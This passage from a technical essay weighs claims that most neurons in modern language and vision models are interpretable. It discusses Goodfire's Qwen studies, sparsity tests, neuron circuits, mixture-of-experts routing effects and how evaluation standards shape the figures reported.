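He also withdraws the best-known example of superposition, a car detector in InceptionV1 that appears to spread its signal over dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car signal from those dog neurons, but he now says that nothing does. They had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. He now finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements. Smaller versions have coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars.

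The word "related" is too loose, because someone looking for a connection between two subjects can almost always find one through a chain of small steps. A researcher could test for this by pairing triggers from two randomly chosen neurons and asking the same judge whether they are related. If the judge connected 40% of these pairs, finding related triggers in a single neuron would be weak evidence that it encodes one feature. Tracking the triggers a neuron gains during training is a better test, because the neuron would fail if a new trigger were not close to something it already detects.

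Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak activations are treated, on the layer's depth, and on what the researcher considers one feature, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. When he looked more closely at some smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

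Tools can also make a neuron look less clean than it is. His Titanic neuron seemed to do unrelated things, but it was often detecting that "boat" comes next, and the tool missed this because it used only earlier text. He kept an overall figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He warns readers not to optimize it or rely on it too heavily.

### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

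A November 2026 companion study by Tigges and colleagues develops Cammarata's claim in more detail. Cammarata is a co-author, so the study is not an independent check.

They tested how many neurons matter at once by removing the weakest 92.2% of activations, which raised the loss by 2.9%. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, the groups of neurons to which the model had routed that token. The model therefore relies mostly on a small share of these neurons for any one token, which makes a single answer easier to trace.

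However, the few neurons that are active on an input can still be entangled. Neuron B, which fires on both birds and cars, could be among the 320 strongest neurons on a bird image and again on a car image. Bricken and colleagues trained neurons to be active one at a time, which is as sparse as a layer can get, and those neurons still mixed features.

The study also looked at modes, the groups of similar circuits in which a neuron takes part. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest, and the others had a small number. This measure is much closer to the causal definition of a clean neuron than sparsity is.

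But a neuron with "one overwhelming mode" can still have a second, rare role, like the study's Colorado neuron, which has an occasional tornado mode. Researchers can ignore that mode when describing what the neuron usually does, but not when claiming that it fires only for Colorado. The number of modes also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and "most neurons" is a weaker claim than 90%.

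For the remaining tests, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.
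- A model wrote text to match the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most informative of these results, because it weights each prediction by its effect on the model. But it is a share of the damage that could be restored, so the share of the total damage is lower. If only 80% of the total could be restored, for instance, the simulation would have repaired 58% of the total. The written text shows that the description names something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that nothing else does. An accurate description of an entangled neuron, with an "or" in it, could pass all three tests.

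### Random text is an easy contrast

The 95% is limited evidence that the descriptions are precise, because random text rarely tests precision. Suppose a neuron fires only on code in the Go language, and its description is "computer code". Half of the test passages activate the neuron. The other half are random, and 4% of those contain code in other languages. The judge gets every activating passage right and 96% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 98%. If the random passages were replaced with Python and Java code, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

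EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has made the same point about descriptions of SAE latents, noting that random counterexamples give only weak evidence of a description's precision.

A description can also miss a second feature and still score well. Suppose half the test passages activate the neuron, and one in ten of those concerns something unrelated that the description leaves out. If the judge misses only those passages, its accuracy is 95%. Passages chosen to resemble the description without activating the neuron would test whether the description is too broad. To find a missing feature, someone would have to read the activating passages that the judge got wrong.

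### A smaller share but a larger number

inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons to keep and measured the rise in loss. The reply fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest also has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models, which are models without experts:

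| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also recalculated Goodfire's figure to include the expert that the original test left untouched. Goodfire's rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. With all the neurons ranked together, the model needs only about 12%.

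These results bear on how much work it takes to explain one output. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons per token, however clean each one is. The results don't show whether the neurons are clean, because a larger model might represent more about each token and so need more neurons. inneratom-ai treats the 90% figure as a separate question and plans a labelling study to test it.

### Circuits made of neurons

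A circuit for one task can be far smaller than the set of neurons a model needs to predict text in general. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" instead of "is" after a plural subject. They measured how well a candidate circuit works by fixing every neuron outside it at its average activation:

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

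where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, using only the circuit, none of the neurons, or the full model. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model. They also fixed the circuit and left everything else running, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and circuits of SAE latents were no sparser.

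Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because researchers scored the layer's outputs, which mix the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimate of each neuron's influence then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Some of the neurons' poor reputation therefore came from how researchers measured them.

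It is less clear whether a person can read these circuits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. The team chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence about those 23 neurons, but they make up only 9% of the circuit, and the team chose them partly because they were readable.

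One of the "say a capital" neurons has a consistent effect across 50 questions about capitals, and adjusting it alone can switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of them. But the experiment covers only these questions, and the neuron could have another role elsewhere. Sparse circuits remove the objection that a task might involve too many neurons to study, but they don't show how many roles each neuron has.

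### What the router contributes

Goodfire tested a mixture-of-experts model, and neurons in experts may look cleaner than other neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used sparse probing to compare neurons in experts with neurons in dense models, across 12 models and 58 concepts. For each concept, they searched every layer and expert for the neurons that predicted it best. Single neurons in experts often had a nearly perfect F1, while single neurons in dense models usually scored lower and had to be combined with others to predict the concept well. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token.

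The most useful comparison was between OLMoE and OLMo-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them on each token, while OLMo-7B uses all of them. OLMoE had cleaner neurons by this test, so a larger total number of parameters can't explain the difference.

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. This is reasonable, because an expert doesn't run on other tokens, but it can make the test easier. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, and routing can upset that balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Searching for the best expert would tend to select such cases.

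inneratom-ai tested the router's contribution directly. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the reply replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

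The three example neurons show why this is hard to interpret. If a router sent every bird to one expert and every car to another, neuron B would never receive both. It would be isolated in practice, and a researcher could safely label it "birds". But the isolation would come from the router, so the result wouldn't show whether networks tend to put unrelated features on one neuron.

The k-means test hasn't yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same explanation may not apply to that model, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token. The explanation can't account for the 90% either, because that figure comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model. Cammarata finds dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, while Herbst and colleagues find a clear difference. Both could be right, because a neuron can have one main function without being a near-perfect detector of any of 58 chosen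 concepts.

### The choice of text

The results also depend on what the models were reading. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that Goodfire's conclusions are only as general as the documents behind them. People want interpretability largely so that they can anticipate strange or harmful behavior, and a neuron that is easy to predict on familiar text may not be easy to predict where it matters. The post proposes several harder tests:

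- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated process;
- random words strung together;
- rare tokens and sequences known to cause odd behavior;
- system prompts and other documents that get special emphasis in training;
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts.

It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than someone could by just reading the prompt. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If a passage is about Colorado, anyone could guess that a Colorado neuron will fire, so a correct prediction adds little to what the reader already knew about the model.

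The post offers no results, and unusual text could make neurons look less clean than they are. A neuron that fires on gibberish may be responding to a chance resemblance, and the rest of the network may not use that activation. But the post is right that "90% of poles" means 90% on a particular kind of text. Someone monitoring a model for jailbreaks needs to know how the neurons behave on jailbreaks.

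### How much can the yardstick explain?

The same network can yield a figure near 90% or near 2%, depending on the standard. The table starts with 90% of poles passing and adds one requirement at a time. The later steps use invented pass rates: half of the neurons pass the third requirement, half of those pass the fourth, and a fifth of those pass the last.

| Requirement added | Share that passes |
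|---|---|
| Each pole has one main job, judged on strong activations | 90% of poles |
| Both of a neuron's poles have one main job, if poles are independent | 81% of neurons |
| Both poles concern the same thing | 41% |
| The weak activations fit too | 20% |
| An automated description scores highly | 4% |

The real pass rates could be very different, and not every requirement would apply to every study. For example, poles can't explain Anthropic's result, because the neurons in the one-layer model are ReLUs, whose activations are never negative, so each has only one pole. Poles matter more for current models, whose neurons can have two.

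The two 2023 studies tested descriptions on different ranges of activations. Bricken and colleagues gave weak activations as much attention as strong ones. OpenAI mixed the strongest examples with random text. For a neuron that rarely fires, this mix mainly tests whether the description separates strong activation from none. That should have made high scores easier to get, so the range of activations probably doesn't explain OpenAI's low figure.

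A more likely reason is that different systems described the neurons. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation from marked passages, while Goodfire's agents could run experiments on the neuron. A neuron with a single but subtle function might therefore fail with GPT-4 and pass with the agents. The standard for what counts as one feature also changed. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" would lose points for specificity on Anthropic's scale, while Cammarata would count it as having one function with offshoots. Shone and Dunlap use another standard, whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and find that this happens in about 1% of cases or fewer.

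### Have the networks become cleaner?

There is some evidence that newer architectures have made neurons cleaner. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 comes closest to comparing architectures by the same measure, because he also retrained the original architecture and found that its deep layers were still messy. The improved version had the same size and training data, so the architecture seems to have made the difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs also make neurons in language models cleaner. Gated neurons may let a layer hold more features without becoming less sparse, and mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly.

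Other evidence suggests that some neurons are less clean in newer or larger models. People did slightly worse on newer image networks than on InceptionV1 in Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction task, though the task was lenient enough that it could have missed an improvement. Dravid and colleagues found that neurons that don't recur across vision models become less clean as the models grow.

Size is the most obvious difference between the language models. The one-layer model had 512 neurons, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. The neuron in the one-layer model that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's account, in which a small network should have coarse neurons that each cover a broad but sensible category.

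The measurement method probably explains more of OpenAI's low figure than of Anthropic's. A GPT-2 XL neuron could pass only if GPT-4 described it well, and better describers have since become available. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the same annotator scored neurons and SAE latents on the same scale, giving the neurons a median of 0 and the latents a median of 12. Interpretable units could clearly score well on that scale, so the neurons' low median reflects the model and not only the scale, at least when weak activations count.

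A direct test would apply both standards to both generations of models. Goodfire's agents could describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and the one-layer model, and a blinded annotator could score Qwen3-32B's neurons across 11 bands of activation. If the older models' neurons scored well under the new methods, most of the gap would come from the difference in standards. If they still scored poorly, and Qwen's neurons scored well on the old scale, most of the gap would come from the networks themselves.
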